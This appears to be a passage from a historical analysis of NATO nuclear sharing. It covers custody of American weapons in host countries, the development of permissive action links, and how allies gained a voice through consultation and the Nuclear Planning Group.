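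Russia then adopted the practice. In June 2022 President Vladimir Putin offered to convert Belarusian Su-25 attack aircraft to carry nuclear weapons, and a year later he announced that the first warheads had reached Belarus. He said that Russia was doing what the United States had done for decades and was not transferring the weapons. Colangelo accepts the parallel and concludes that Russia's arrangement is legal if NATO's is, as long as Russia keeps ultimate authority over the weapons. President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus has put that authority in doubt by claiming a personal veto over the weapons and saying, "These are our weapons and we will use them."

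Under the American reading of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, nuclear sharing is lawful only while the supplier keeps control of the weapons, so a supplier that relies on this reading cannot guarantee its host access to them. NATO governments therefore stress American custody when they defend sharing to other parties to the treaty, and the hosts' participation when they defend it to their own allies.

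### Greece and Turkey, 1974

Each host's troops guarded the outside of the storage sites in their country, and in July 1974 two hosts, Greece and Turkey, came close to fighting each other. Greece's military government staged a coup against the president of Cyprus, and on 20 July Turkey invaded the island. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told the British foreign secretary, James Callaghan, that the nuclear weapons in both countries "had been secured".

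The danger in Turkey continued after the fighting ended. Congress halted military aid in February 1975 because Turkey had used American equipment in the invasion of Cyprus. Turkey responded by closing American installations, except the air bases at Incirlik and Izmir, which had NATO missions. That summer President Ford discussed the nuclear weapons in Turkey with his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General George Brown. Brown said that during the takeover of the installations "a couple of Turks wandered into these areas", presumably meaning the storage sites.

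NATO's "act of force" definition of custody left open who should use force in response. According to Brown, if an American officer at the site lost contact with the outside, he had "the discretion to start shooting". Brown wanted to change the instructions so that the officer would fire only in an obvious raid. A junior officer with a dead telephone might have had to decide whether a few Turkish soldiers were lost or leading an attack, and a mistake either way could have been disastrous.

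Schlesinger planned to avoid a "nasty incident" by telling the Turkish government that there had been some mistake and then taking the weapons out. Turkey made no move against the weapons, and Brown thought the Turks had behaved responsibly. The Pentagon was still uneasy, and in September 1975 a memorandum to Schlesinger noted that many in Congress believed certain storage sites were vulnerable to "takeover in a coup", though censors have removed the names of the countries.

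### Incirlik, 2016

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Turkish tanker aircraft from Incirlik, the base where the United States stored about 50 nuclear bombs, refuelled the plotters' fighters. After the coup failed, the authorities arrested the base's Turkish commander, General Bekir Ercan Van, and cut off outside power to the base. The Americans ran their part of it on generators for about a week.

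Nobody is known to have tried to reach the bombs. They were in underground vaults and had coded locks, so a rebel unit would have had a much harder task than one facing a loaded aircraft in 1960. But the custodians could have been in difficulty whichever side won, because the officer responsible for the host's side of the base was accused of joining the coup and the loyal government cut the power.

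The question came up again in October 2019, when Turkey and the United States were at odds over Syria. Erdoğan had recently complained that other countries had nuclear weapons and Turkey did not, saying "This I cannot accept", according to the National Security Archive.

### Signs of failing custody

Custody can weaken long before anyone seizes a weapon. The most visible sign is that a weapon is kept with the forces that would use it and no essential part is held back. By that test, however well the guards behaved, custody of the weapons on the alert aircraft and the Jupiter missiles was already weak in 1960.

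A less obvious sign is that officials in the supplier's capital cannot describe what happens at the sites. In February 1961 State Department officials admitted they had only just received the detailed custody arrangements from the Pentagon, although the department had already assured Moscow that the United States kept "exclusive custody". The previous summer they had sent someone to look at typical sites, but Norstad objected and he got no further than Paris. The officials concluded that once warheads were mounted on missiles or aircraft, it was virtually impossible to judge an arrangement without seeing it.

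Congress was no better informed. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy complained that it had not heard about Norstad's alert order until after the procedures took effect in July 1960. The law obliged the Defense Department to tell the committee even about pending matters, as the committee's staff director, James Ramey, pointed out in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*.

Custodians are also in a weak position if they need the host's help to do their job in a crisis. The 1960 inspectors recommended that American detachments have their own vehicles for evacuating warheads, their own means of destroying them and a separate communications network. The power cut at Incirlik showed that detachments also need their own electricity supply.

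The last sign is that the supplier can no longer take its weapons home without worrying about how the host will react. In 1972 American officials studied a withdrawal from an Asian host whose name remains secret, though the deployment dates match Taiwan's. They thought the host was unlikely to seize the weapons, but the defence secretary had already ordered a cut in the number of bombs, partly so that the Americans could remove or disable the rest more quickly. The officials thought the host would very probably adapt if it had 12 to 18 months' notice, but they warned that notice could also increase the danger that it would act to keep the weapons.

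## Replacing guards with codes: permissive action links

Host troops could outnumber the American guards at an allied base, and the custodians who held back a weapon's arming plug had to keep it near the weapon for it to be useful. A permissive action link (PAL) replaces the plug with a code, which a headquarters hundreds of miles away can keep and send once the president permits use. Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist who has studied the locks' history, gives their original name as "Prohibited Action Link". He says the original motive was to guard against allies, though PALs also guard against terrorists, enemy states and rogue American troops.

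### From the laboratories to the White House

During the 1960 inspection of NATO bases, Harold Agnew asked a young American sentry what he would do if an allied pilot tried to take off with an American bomb. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot, but Agnew told him to shoot the bomb.

Agnew also proposed a better safeguard, an electronic lock whose master control would stay in American hands. He meant it for cases such as a seizure or a "Colonel's Revolt". The committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, recalled the proposal at a secret hearing in September 1962, and the National Security Archive has published the transcript. An atomic energy commissioner was travelling with the inspectors, and the weapons laboratories started work on the lock soon after the group came home.

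The Pentagon was divided. In mid-1961 Marvin Stern, one of its research officials, proposed mechanical and electronic "interlocks", though he thought the electronic kind was years away. At about the same time, the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that the stockpile arrangements needed no changes. John Pender, a State Department lawyer, read both papers, according to a commentary reprinted in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*. The chiefs' tone disturbed him because it suggested that units in the field would use their weapons as they saw fit, without waiting for the president. He also noticed that Stern's locks could not stop an ally from seizing a weapon, although they would probably remove the main reason for doing so.

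The Berlin crisis made control over the nuclear weapons in Europe an urgent matter. At the end of August 1961 Kennedy asked for stronger control, and a task force under General Earle Partridge recommended giving the new lock priority. Rusk's *NATO Nuclear Safeguards* (1961), a memorandum from the secretary of state to Kennedy, describes the device as a combination lock whose number the custodians would learn only at the moment of authorisation.

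Two laboratories were by then pursuing different versions. General Maxwell Taylor visited both and compared their work in *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link* (1962). Sandia had a simple combination lock, mainly for the Jupiter missiles, and could fit it within months. The lock guarded against deliberate misuse, but an intruder who knew how to take a warhead apart could get past it in two to four hours. Livermore wanted a lock that would also withstand tampering, sabotage and the theft of a whole weapon, but it would take several years and work only in new weapons. Taylor found that the scientists had been setting their own objectives, since nobody had told them which weapons to protect, how long they had, or who in the chain of command would hold the code.

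### Wiesner's five alternatives

Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to find out what was technically possible and what it would cost. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains Wiesner's reply of 29 May and the order that followed.

Wiesner listed four purposes a lock might serve, each technically harder than the one before:

1. to stop a disturbed individual;
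2. to meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in battle;
4. to make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it.

He thought existing measures already met the first purpose, at least in part. The fourth would need a mechanism that destroyed the weapon if anyone tried to bypass the lock, and nobody had developed one. He considered the legal question outside his review. He started with the best equipment available and asked how quickly the United States could install it, rather than choosing a purpose and designing for it.

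The equipment varied with the weapon. Most aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Bombs that could not easily take this lock would get a mechanical combination lock over the arming-plug socket. For those bombs, and for short-range missiles and 8-inch shells, custodians would keep the plugs in safes that could destroy their contents. The programme had no equipment for the Davy Crockett, a very small weapon that might have to be placed near the front line, where the risk of losing control of it was high.

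Wiesner then set out five programmes, each wider than the last.

| Alternative | Weapons covered | Total cost | Estimated completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey; bombs for allied aircraft on quick-reaction alert | $2.9 million | June 1963 |
| II | All weapons for allied forces, except those for British delivery systems based in Britain | $8.1 million | October 1963 |
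| III | All weapons for allied forces, including those British systems | $10.2 million | December 1963 |
| IV | Alternative III plus American forces' NATO weapons, except those on American systems based in Britain | $15.2 million | March 1964 |
| V | Alternative IV plus American weapons based in Britain and on carriers in European waters | $23.4 million | August 1964 |

Alternative III would have been enough if the only danger had been an ally seizing a weapon. Adding the weapons of American forces cost another $13.2 million, more than half the cost of the full programme, and took eight more months.

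### Kennedy's choice

On 6 June 1962 Kennedy chose Alternative V. National Security Action Memorandum 160 committed the United States to buy locks for all nuclear weapons "now dispersed and to be dispersed to NATO commands", for both American and allied forces. The defence secretary was to draw up an installation schedule and consult the State Department about the political problems of assigning some weapons to Americans and others to allies. The Atomic Energy Commission was to begin urgent research on better locks.

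The memorandum gives no reason for including American forces, but Kennedy's advisers had already given a military one. Dean Acheson, the former secretary of state, had argued that without effective safeguards the United States might be unable to keep a conventional battle in Europe from turning automatically into a nuclear war. In such a battle, an American artillery commander about to lose his guns could be as dangerous as an allied one.

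The United States also had a diplomatic reason not to lock only the weapons meant for allies, because each host country would have known that the lock was meant to restrain it. Officials from the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the United States had to apply a principle of uniformity in NATO's nuclear plans. The administration had already made some sacrifice to do so. After deciding not to give allied alert squadrons two-stage weapons (hydrogen bombs), it took them away from American alert squadrons as well.

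Holifield's committee had been the first to press for the locks but now objected that Kennedy had gone too far. Several members had written in May to oppose a uniform approach, arguing that Congress had required separate agreements with each ally so that it could judge each case individually. At the September hearing Holifield complained about locks on "weapons on our own ships and in our own custody", where he thought they could only cause delay. The committee also wanted some experience operating the devices before Congress paid $23.3 million to put them on everything.

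Kennedy did not narrow the programme. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put it in the top class of national projects. In a memorandum of 13 November, Kennedy (1963) approved procedures for writing nuclear safety rules and asked for a summary of how the locks would operate.

By then the Jupiters and Thors were gone, and the Jupiters had been removed before the earliest date in Wiesner's table. The bombs, shells and short-range rockets remained, and their numbers were growing.

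### Inside the lock

To unlock a PAL, the operator enters a code at an accessible point on the weapon or, for some bombs, from the cockpit. A decoder inside the weapon, where people cannot reach it, keeps the arming circuits disconnected until it receives the right code.

The decoder has to be deep inside the weapon because someone with tools, knowledge and a few undisturbed hours can get past a lock on the outside without the code. The first locks were attached to weapons that already existed, so the designers had little choice about where to put them. Later designers placed the lock among the weapon's essential parts, so that an intruder would have to dismantle the weapon and rebuild it correctly. They also made weapons that disable themselves permanently when someone tampers with them and then have to go back to the factory. Livermore had shown by 1964 that this could work.

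A supplier therefore has to plan for the best kind of lock before it builds the weapon. For this reason, Wiesner recommended in 1962 building an electronic lock into the circuitry of every future weapon, whether or not anyone yet intended to use the lock.

Published histories divide the locks into categories but disagree on some details, including whether Category C was more than a late version of Category B.

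| Type | Code length | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 digits, later 4 | Later versions let two people each hold half of the combination |
| Category A | 4 digits (5 in some accounts) | Electromechanical switch for missile warheads; crews plugged in a portable unit to enter the code |
| Category B | 4 digits | For bombs; crews could enter the code from the cockpit, check it, relock the weapon or change the code; later models limited the number of tries |
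| Category C | 6 digits | Too many wrong codes disabled the bomb |
| Category D | 6 digits | Accepted several codes, for unlocking different groups of weapons, for training or for disabling the weapon |
| Category F | 12 digits | Similar to Category D, with a much longer code |

The new types replaced the old ones slowly. In 1981, almost 20 years after Kennedy's order, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

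### The chance of guessing a code

A code of *n* digits has 10ⁿ possible values. Someone who knows nothing about the code and makes *t* different guesses has a *t* / 10ⁿ chance of finding it.

| Code length | Possible codes | Chance of success in 10 tries | Chance of success in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 6 digits | 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
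| 12 digits | 1 trillion | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

If a lock allows unlimited tries, its protection depends on how long guessing takes. At ten seconds per guess, a figure chosen only for illustration, trying every four-digit code would take about 28 hours, every six-digit code 116 days, and every twelve-digit code more than 300,000 years. An unlimited four-digit lock would therefore stop a disturbed pilot, who has minutes, but not a government that had captured the base and could hold it for a couple of days. With a limit of ten tries, guessing would fail 999 times in 1,000 even against a four-digit code.

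Captors who seize a whole depot have a better chance of opening a weapon than captors who seize only one. Suppose the depot held 100 weapons, each with a four-digit code and a limit of ten tries before it was disabled. If every weapon had the same code, the captors could spread 1,000 different guesses across them and would have a 1 in 10 chance of finding it. They could then open every weapon they had not yet disabled. If the codes were all different, the chance of opening at least one weapon would be nearly the same, about 9.5%, but each correct guess would open only one. With six-digit codes, the chance would be about 1 in 1,000 in both cases.

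Accepting several codes also makes guessing easier. If a six-digit lock had ten working codes instead of one, the chance of guessing a working code in ten tries would rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 10,000. A twelve-digit lock could accept extra codes and still be very hard to guess.

None of this arithmetic helps if someone leaks the code or writes it where others can see it. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said in 2004 that the Air Force had for years kept the unlock code for its Minuteman missiles in the United States at eight zeros. The Air Force has denied this.

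### Always and never

A nuclear weapon should always work when the president orders its use and never work otherwise. American officials and historians often call this the "always/never" requirement. "Never" covers both accidents and disobedience, which require different devices. Safety mechanisms prevent a fire, a crash or a faulty component from setting off a nuclear explosion, and American designers aim to keep the odds of one below one in a billion in normal conditions and one in a million in an accident. A PAL is meant to stop people from deliberately setting off the weapon without authorization.

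A lock added so that a weapon is never used without authorization must also open reliably, so that the weapon always works when its use is ordered. Wiesner thought the mechanism was too simple to be a problem. He described the difficulty as one of communication and management, since a weapon would be useless until its code arrived. But he argued that the code could be sent anywhere an order to fire could be sent. If necessary, a commander could also give the code to the American custodian in advance, and the weapon would be as ready as it had been without the lock.

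General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was not persuaded. He told the committee in September 1962 that communications in a nuclear war were "going to be tenuous", and that an explosion might destroy a headquarters and leave American troops holding weapons that did not work. He warned that the United States could be "disarmed in effect" by a device it had hurried into service.

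He had reason to worry about communications, because in 1960 the inspectors had found a base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. Partridge's task force feared that, even under the existing procedures, an attack might destroy the weapons in Europe before anyone could authorise their use. In response, the Pentagon began studying the links between each weapon site and the American headquarters in Europe. Lemnitzer (1962) reported in *Joint Chiefs of Staff Briefing NATO Nuclear Capabilities and Problem Areas* that the headquarters would also send simulated release messages without warning to find out what reached the sites.

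How much a lock reduces readiness depends partly on how the code is sent. Suppose an order has a 90% chance of reaching a unit. If the code comes in the same message, the unit can fire 90% of the time, just as it could without the lock. If the code comes separately, over a channel that also works 90% of the time and fails independently, the unit can fire 81% of the time.

Besides radio, Lemnitzer and Wiesner disagreed about whether an isolated unit should be able to decide for itself to fire. In the 10% of cases in which no order arrives, a unit can still fire unlocked weapons but not locked ones. Many officers regarded this restriction as a serious loss, because a cut-off commander under nuclear attack might have good reason to think the president would have wanted him to shoot. For Kennedy, preventing a unit from firing without an order was much of the reason for the locks. Better communications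 could make such cases rarer but could not settle the disagreement.

Whoever manages the codes must decide how widely to distribute them. A code held at only one headquarters is easy to protect but easily lost in an attack. Giving it to every custodian reduces that risk, but the code then no longer restrains anyone who can reach a custodian. The United States came to keep the codes at a number of command posts, above the level of the troops with the weapons, and to change them periodically. The president carries different codes, which prove that an order is genuine but do not unlock the weapons.

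The Federation of American Scientists concluded in 1986 that the alliance could not reconcile the military's need for timely use with the politicians' wish for absolute control. An article in War on the Rocks reaches a similar conclusion about limited nuclear war. The lock works until the president authorises use. After a first limited strike, some units may already have usable weapons, so the danger that a unit will fire without permission is greater just when leaders are trying to stop the war from escalating.

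### How commanders and allies took it

Some senior generals took Kennedy's order as an insult. According to *When your security is too secure*, a November 2025 post on a cryptography mailing list, they thought the president too young and too liberal, and saw the locks as a sign that he distrusted the armed forces. The post attributes the order instead to worries about host countries and about Soviet-bloc troops overrunning the bases. The post is right about how the programme began, but the generals were partly right too. Wiesner's third purpose was to prevent unauthorised use by "our own or allied military forces", and Kennedy paid extra to cover both.

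The services later found an advantage in the locks. Bunkers were obvious targets, so in a crisis commanders wanted to scatter the weapons, but scattered weapons were harder to guard. A lock inside each weapon let commanders disperse them without giving up control.

Installation was still slow, particularly where no foreign troops were involved. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision about America's own long-range missiles until officials had considered a feasibility study. Strategic bombers and missiles did not all have coded controls until about 1977. When Greece and Turkey nearly went to war in 1974, more than a decade after Kennedy's order, the defence secretary learned that many tactical weapons in Europe still had no PAL. Fitting the rest took about two more years.

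Uniformity made the locks look less like a sign of distrust to the allies, since a German or Italian officer could see that the American battery down the road had the same device. But the Americans would get their code from their own government, while the Germans and Italians would get theirs from a foreign one. Italy had asked for "control in the use" of the weapons on its soil, and the lock gave it none. The lock also removed the possibility that a host's troops could take the weapons and use them in a desperate moment, which a worried host might have valued even if nobody mentioned it.

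Britain did not put coded locks on its own weapons. The BBC reported in 2007 that the RAF's nuclear bombs, in service until 1998, could be armed with a simple key, and that the Royal Navy had once argued that it would be invidious to suggest that senior officers might disobey clear orders. British Trident submarines can still launch without a code from the shore, because the government wants them to be able to retaliate even if an attack has destroyed London and any codes held there. The US Navy resisted locks for similar reasons and added a control system to its missile submarines only in the late 1990s. Agnew had proposed the lock because foreign troops were handling the weapons, and neither navy had that problem.

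### No code for the host

The dual key on the Thor missiles let either government prevent their use by withholding its key. A PAL gives that power only to the holder of the code, which is the United States. If the president released the code to an American artillery unit in Germany, the unit could open the lock whether or not the German government agreed.

Some of the early combination locks let two people each hold half of the number, so that neither could unlock the weapon alone. In principle, an official of the host government could have held one of the halves. The United States instead used the feature to guard against one person acting alone, and relied on agreements and consultation to give the host a say in what American units did.

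## Giving the host a voice: consultation, planning and real influence

Every host could refuse to let its own crews use an American weapon, but for West Germany this removed only a small part of the danger. In a war, American and British units might have fired nuclear weapons from German soil at Soviet forces that had already reached German towns, and Bonn could not have prevented this by grounding its own aircraft. According to *Promoting Integration and Avoiding Isolation* (2020), published by AICGS, an institute that studies German-American relations, West Germany was the only NATO member certain to be destroyed by its allies' nuclear weapons.

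In February 1966 the allies without nuclear weapons asked for assurances of a timely nuclear response if they were attacked, no premature nuclear strikes (especially from their own territory), and an equal sharing of the risk of devastation. The first two are hard to combine, because giving every ally a veto would make a timely strike less likely as well as a premature one. Not every ally wanted a say, either. In the mid-1950s some Danish officials worried that the public would press the government to say no if it knew Denmark could influence a nuclear decision.

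### The Athens guidelines

For most of NATO's first decade, its members hardly discussed how they would decide to use nuclear weapons. *No Annihilation Without Representation* (Michaels, 2022) gives the fullest account of what followed. In January 1954, John Foster Dulles said that the United States would rely on retaliating instantly "at places of our own choosing". Canada's foreign minister, Lester Pearson, wondered whether "our" included the allies and suggested the slogan "No annihilation without consultation". That April, Dulles told the allies that the United States would consult them, except when the delay would endanger their security.

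By 1960 senior officers disagreed about the rules for using nuclear weapons. General Adolf Heusinger, the head of the West German armed forces, believed NATO's supreme commander needed the unanimous approval of the North Atlantic Council. Others thought American commanders already had authority to fire if attacked. Early in 1962 the alliance's secretary general, Dirk Stikker, proposed either weighted voting or a decision by a small group of states, but the United States accepted neither.

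When ministers met in Athens in May 1962, they agreed on guidelines that tied consultation to the kind of attack.

| Soviet action | What the allies could expect |
|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on NATO | "Extremely limited" opportunities to consult |
| Large conventional attack | Consultation "anticipated" |
| More ambiguous attack that conventional forces could not hold | Prior consultation in the North Atlantic Council |

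All of this applied only "time and circumstances permitting". A US Senate committee report of 1985 concluded from this clause that consultation was not mandatory, and noted that the chain of command did not require it before releasing nuclear weapons. The commitment was therefore firmest for a limited incursion and weakest for the kind of war that would have harmed the hosts most. Washington also agreed in 1962 to consult the council about using nuclear weapons anywhere in the world, if time permitted, but it did not consult NATO during the Cuban missile crisis, five months after Athens.

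According to The Press' *NUCLEAR ARMS* (1962), the allies had wanted the guidelines to guarantee that the United States would not reduce its nuclear arms in the alliance on its own initiative. In the Athens communiqué, reprinted in NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group*, the United States confirmed that it would keep providing the weapons NATO's defence needed.

The Athens meeting did not settle the procedure. That July General Maxwell Taylor told President Kennedy that the exact steps for reaching a council decision had "never been officially defined". When asked during a 1966 exercise what he did with requests to use nuclear weapons, General Lyman Lemnitzer, by then NATO's supreme commander, said he put them on the secretary general's desk.

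### The Multilateral Force

Some American officials wanted to go beyond consultation and make the allies part-owners of nuclear weapons. In December 1960 the United States told the council that it planned to create a Multilateral Force (MLF). Cumplido Muñoz, in *La Fuerza Multilateral y la multiplicidad nuclear en la OTAN*, describes it as a naval force armed with ballistic missiles, with multinational crews under NATO command. The plan at first allowed for bombers and submarines, but in February 1963 Kennedy settled on surface ships. According to Alberque (2017), the United States hoped to give West Germany a greater voice in nuclear decisions while ruling out a German bomb.

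The ships would have given West Germany a say but not assured access. *The Special Committee* (Hughes, 1966), a secret analysis by the State Department's intelligence chief, explains that Germany would have helped decide when and where to use a small part of the alliance's strategic force, but the United States would have kept its veto. In 1963, the nuclear strategist Klaus Knorr proposed that five states decide by majority vote in wartime instead, so that three states without nuclear weapons could outvote the United States and Britain. This would have given the allies access without American consent, which no American government was likely to accept.

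The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, feared that West Germany would push for this change from unanimity to majority voting. In December 1964 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, said that Moscow would regard the force as "a hostile act". France opposed it because it would strengthen American leadership of NATO and draw West Germany closer to Washington. The German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, made matters worse by saying that if the allies could not agree, Bonn and Washington would share nuclear weapons between themselves.

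Britain, also uneasy about German access, proposed an Atlantic Nuclear Force instead. It would have combined most of Britain's nuclear bombers with British and American missile submarines, and given the other allies a part in some jointly owned ships. The Bavarian politician Franz Josef Strauss joked that one nonexistent fleet had torpedoed another. In December 1964 President Johnson stopped pressing the allies to agree to the multilateral force (MLF), but according to *Killing the MLF*, the idea survived well into 1966 and the British deserve some of the credit for ending it.

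By September 1966 Hughes thought the German demand for "hardware", meaning shared ownership of weapons, had lost much of its urgency. War seemed less likely than it had in the early 1960s, and Germany knew that most of its allies preferred a non-proliferation treaty to a shared fleet.

### The Nuclear Planning Group

Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, proposed a different solution in May 1965, a committee of four or five defense ministers to discuss nuclear planning. Ten countries wanted to join, so the allies moved the sensitive discussions into a working group of five. The United States, Britain, West Germany and Italy took four of the seats. The Dutch minister had instructions to insist on a seat for a smaller country, and his government wanted that country to be the Netherlands. The ministers drew lots for the fifth seat, which went to Turkey.

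In November 1965 McNamara gave the full committee a breakdown of the nuclear stockpile in Europe by type of weapon, host country and nationality of the forces that would use it. The working group's first meeting, in February 1966, opened with the allies' questions. McNamara said afterwards that he had learned more about his colleagues' views in three hours than in the previous five years. In April the group discussed the results of British war games in Germany involving tactical nuclear weapons. The ministers agreed it was hard to predict whether NATO would gain by using such weapons first in anything short of a general war. The German defence minister usually put on record that a committee could not replace a jointly owned force, but he did not do so this time.

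NATO made the arrangement permanent in December 1966 as the Nuclear Planning Group. Seven defence ministers attended its first meeting, in Washington in April 1967. The four largest members had permanent seats and smaller allies took turns until 1979. The group then opened to every member, though France stayed out. The secretary general now chairs it. According to Warsight's *Strategic shift* (2026), the United States permanently chairs the group's senior advisory body, the High Level Group. In *NATO's Nuclear Communiqués*, walberque recalls that the ministers issued a communiqué after each meeting until June 2007.

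During the Cold War the NPG dealt with peacetime policy and would have had no substantive part in a wartime decision. The allies would have consulted in the council or, after France left the integrated military command in 1966, in the Defence Planning Committee, which met without France. According to NATO's 2022 fact sheet, a nuclear mission now needs the NPG's approval. But Kamp (2025), in *Basics of a New Nuclear Strategy for NATO*, finds that the alliance has no agreed nuclear strategy today, and that its last public review of nuclear policy, in 2012, contained no rules for consultation. It is therefore unclear how the ministers would decide in a crisis.

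### Rules for consultation after 1967

At the end of 1967 NATO adopted a strategy called flexible response. It would try to stop an attack with conventional forces and, if that failed, escalate deliberately, perhaps with a few nuclear strikes. A limited first strike might leave time for discussion, so the allies had more reason to press for a say in nuclear decisions.

West Germany asked for hosts to have a "special influence". In 1968 the allies agreed to give "special weight" to the views of three groups of countries: those on or from whose territory the weapons would be used, those that supplied the warheads, and those that supplied or manned the aircraft or missiles. If a German aircraft dropped an American bomb on an invading army in Germany, Germany would qualify by territory and by aircraft, and the United States by warhead. The allies did not define how much "special weight" counted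 for, and it did not give any country a veto.

The secretary general, Manlio Brosio, sent the allies a questionnaire that summer asking who could start a consultation, who would take the final decision, and whether the aim was to reach a common judgment. The United States chose not to reply. Canadian and British representatives suggested that the council should be able to veto a strike even after the president had released the weapons. American officials objected that an enemy could then paralyse NATO by cutting off the council. In 1974 Donald Rumsfeld, then the American ambassador to NATO, told colleagues that the aim of consultation was not "the development of a collective view".

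The allies made more progress on agreeing what nuclear weapons were for. In November 1969 they adopted provisional guidelines for a first use, but they did not agree until 1986 on what to do if the enemy kept fighting. Kamp says the 1986 guidelines mainly reflected the European preference for using nuclear weapons as a political signal. The American military had preferred to use them in large numbers on the battlefield.

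Some hosts obtained more in private than the alliance as a whole would offer:

- **Italy** had asked for control over the use of every nuclear weapon on its territory, and by January 1962 American negotiators had given way.
- **Britain** had its joint-decision understanding, which also covered American weapons kept there for Dutch maritime aircraft.
- **West Germany** reached a consultation agreement with the Johnson administration and then sought further reassurance from President Nixon. From 1971 the British prime minister also had to "consult directly with" the chancellor before releasing British nuclear weapons stored in Germany, but did not need the chancellor's agreement.

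Other hosts had nothing comparable. A Kennedy administration document published by the National Security Archive (2020) discusses which governments Washington had to consult. It also covers countries where the United States had deployed nuclear weapons but believed it did not need to consult the government.

### From a commander's request to a pilot's order

Descriptions of the wartime procedure from the 1970s and 1980s differ in detail, but together with the custody rules and coded locks, they suggest roughly the following sequence for a strike by an allied aircraft carrying an American bomb.

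1. A front-line commander who cannot hold an attack asks for nuclear weapons, and the request goes up to NATO's supreme commander.
2. The supreme commander warns the governments that a request may be coming and then sends it. General Bernard Rogers, who held the post in 1982, said he would send it simultaneously to NATO's political authorities, every member's defence minister and the two nuclear powers.
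3. The governments instruct their ambassadors at NATO. The ambassadors discuss the request, and the secretary general passes their views to Washington and London. Meanwhile the British prime minister talks to the president and the German chancellor.
4. The president decides and informs the supreme commander and the allies.
5. If the president approves, the order and the unlocking code go to the American custodians at the base, who release the bomb.
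6. The host government allows its crew to fly.

The president or the host government could stop the mission, but an ally's objection during the ambassadors' discussion could not. West Germany worried that the supreme commander might send German crews on a nuclear mission without asking Bonn, so in 1967 it proposed that any selective use of nuclear weapons by its forces should require its confirmation.

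NATO rehearsed the procedure regularly and found it slow. After a 1975 exercise, American officials worried about how long the messages took to reach the capitals. A participant in a 1968 exercise noticed staff officers trying to make the military situation sound desperate enough for leaders to approve their requests. In a real war, governments far from the front would have had to judge requests written this way, perhaps within hours.

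The exercises were a poor test of political consultation because senior politicians seldom took part. The West German ambassador complained in 1975 that other countries, unlike his own, had not sent high-level people. No political authorities participated in the 1983 exercise Able Archer, which practised the move from conventional to nuclear war.

American officials also considered ways to avoid the full procedure. A 1969 memorandum to President Nixon discussed letting the supreme commander, always an American general, raise the matter informally with Washington before the other allies knew he was considering using nuclear weapons. Even after a formal request, the United States would not have to consult NATO until it had tentatively decided to approve it. An ally might still have changed the president's mind, but it would have joined the discussion late.

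### How much influence the hosts had

Hosts changed NATO's nuclear plans. Until the mid-1960s, only the United States and Britain chose targets. The Americans preferred targets in Europe, including some in NATO countries, and wanted to delay strikes on Soviet territory for as long as possible to avoid retaliation against the United States. The Europeans wanted strikes on the Soviet Union itself, so that the superpowers could not confine a nuclear war to Europe. According to Kamp, the United States gradually made concessions and agreed to discuss possible targets regularly at a conference with its allies.

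In *The Case for Nuclear Consultation with NATO* (2016), Lutsch, a historian of West German nuclear policy, considers the 1969 guidelines central to European confidence in American protection. The negotiations exposed disagreements, but the allies learned from one another and reached a compromise. Maloney, writing about Canada, also argues that nuclear planning was not a "one-way street" and that allies used the dialogue effectively to protect their interests.

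Lutsch's best example is from 1979, when Britain and West Germany pushed a reluctant American government to base new American missiles in Europe that could reach the Soviet Union. That December, NATO decided to deploy Pershing II and cruise missiles from 1983 while offering to negotiate with Moscow. The allies influenced a major decision about American weapons, rather than just being consulted on one the United States had already made.

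West Germany did not get control of the missiles, and apparently did not want it. British officials noted in 1983 that German domestic politics ruled out even indirectly sharing control of a weapon that could strike Soviet territory. The hosts gained some practical power over the cruise missiles, because crews were supposed to drive them off their bases before firing. The 1985 Senate report said that the need for local cooperation gave host governments "an effective potential veto". This veto was imperfect because the missiles could technically be launched from inside the bases.

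The first argument for calling these arrangements symbolic is that the US president could decide alone. No host could force a consultation, and the allies could not be sure that Washington would turn to them first in a crisis. In 1973 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to consult each other urgently if they risked nuclear war. Washington had discussed the text with Britain but not with all the other allies. The German defence minister, Georg Leber, said many German officials thought the agreement obliged the superpowers to talk to each other before using nuclear weapons, which seemed to undermine NATO's strategy. American officials replied that their obligations to the allies had not changed.

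Germany's attempt to have the American bombs removed is the clearest recent failure. In 2009 Foreign Minister Guido Westerwelle announced that Germany would press within NATO for their removal. He was encouraged by President Obama's call that April for a world without nuclear weapons and, according to AICGS's *Germany and its American Nukes* (2012), by the popularity of anti-nuclear positions in German politics. The foreign ministers of Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Norway joined him in February 2010. But NATO's 28 members decided against removal, and both the American nuclear review of April 2010 and NATO's new strategy that November reaffirmed the role of nuclear deterrence. Coletta (2013), who doubts that deterrence logic justified keeping the bombs, notes that the United States went along with the status quo.

 

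Luxembourg and Norway had no American bombs, but Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands did, so three host governments had asked for a change and did not get it. But Germany had asked the alliance to decide together, which let the other members refuse. Germany did not order the bombs out or withdraw its pilots from the nuclear mission. The episode is good evidence that a host could not persuade the alliance to change its policy when the United States and other allies preferred to keep it, but weaker evidence about what would have happened if Germany had refused to go on hosting.

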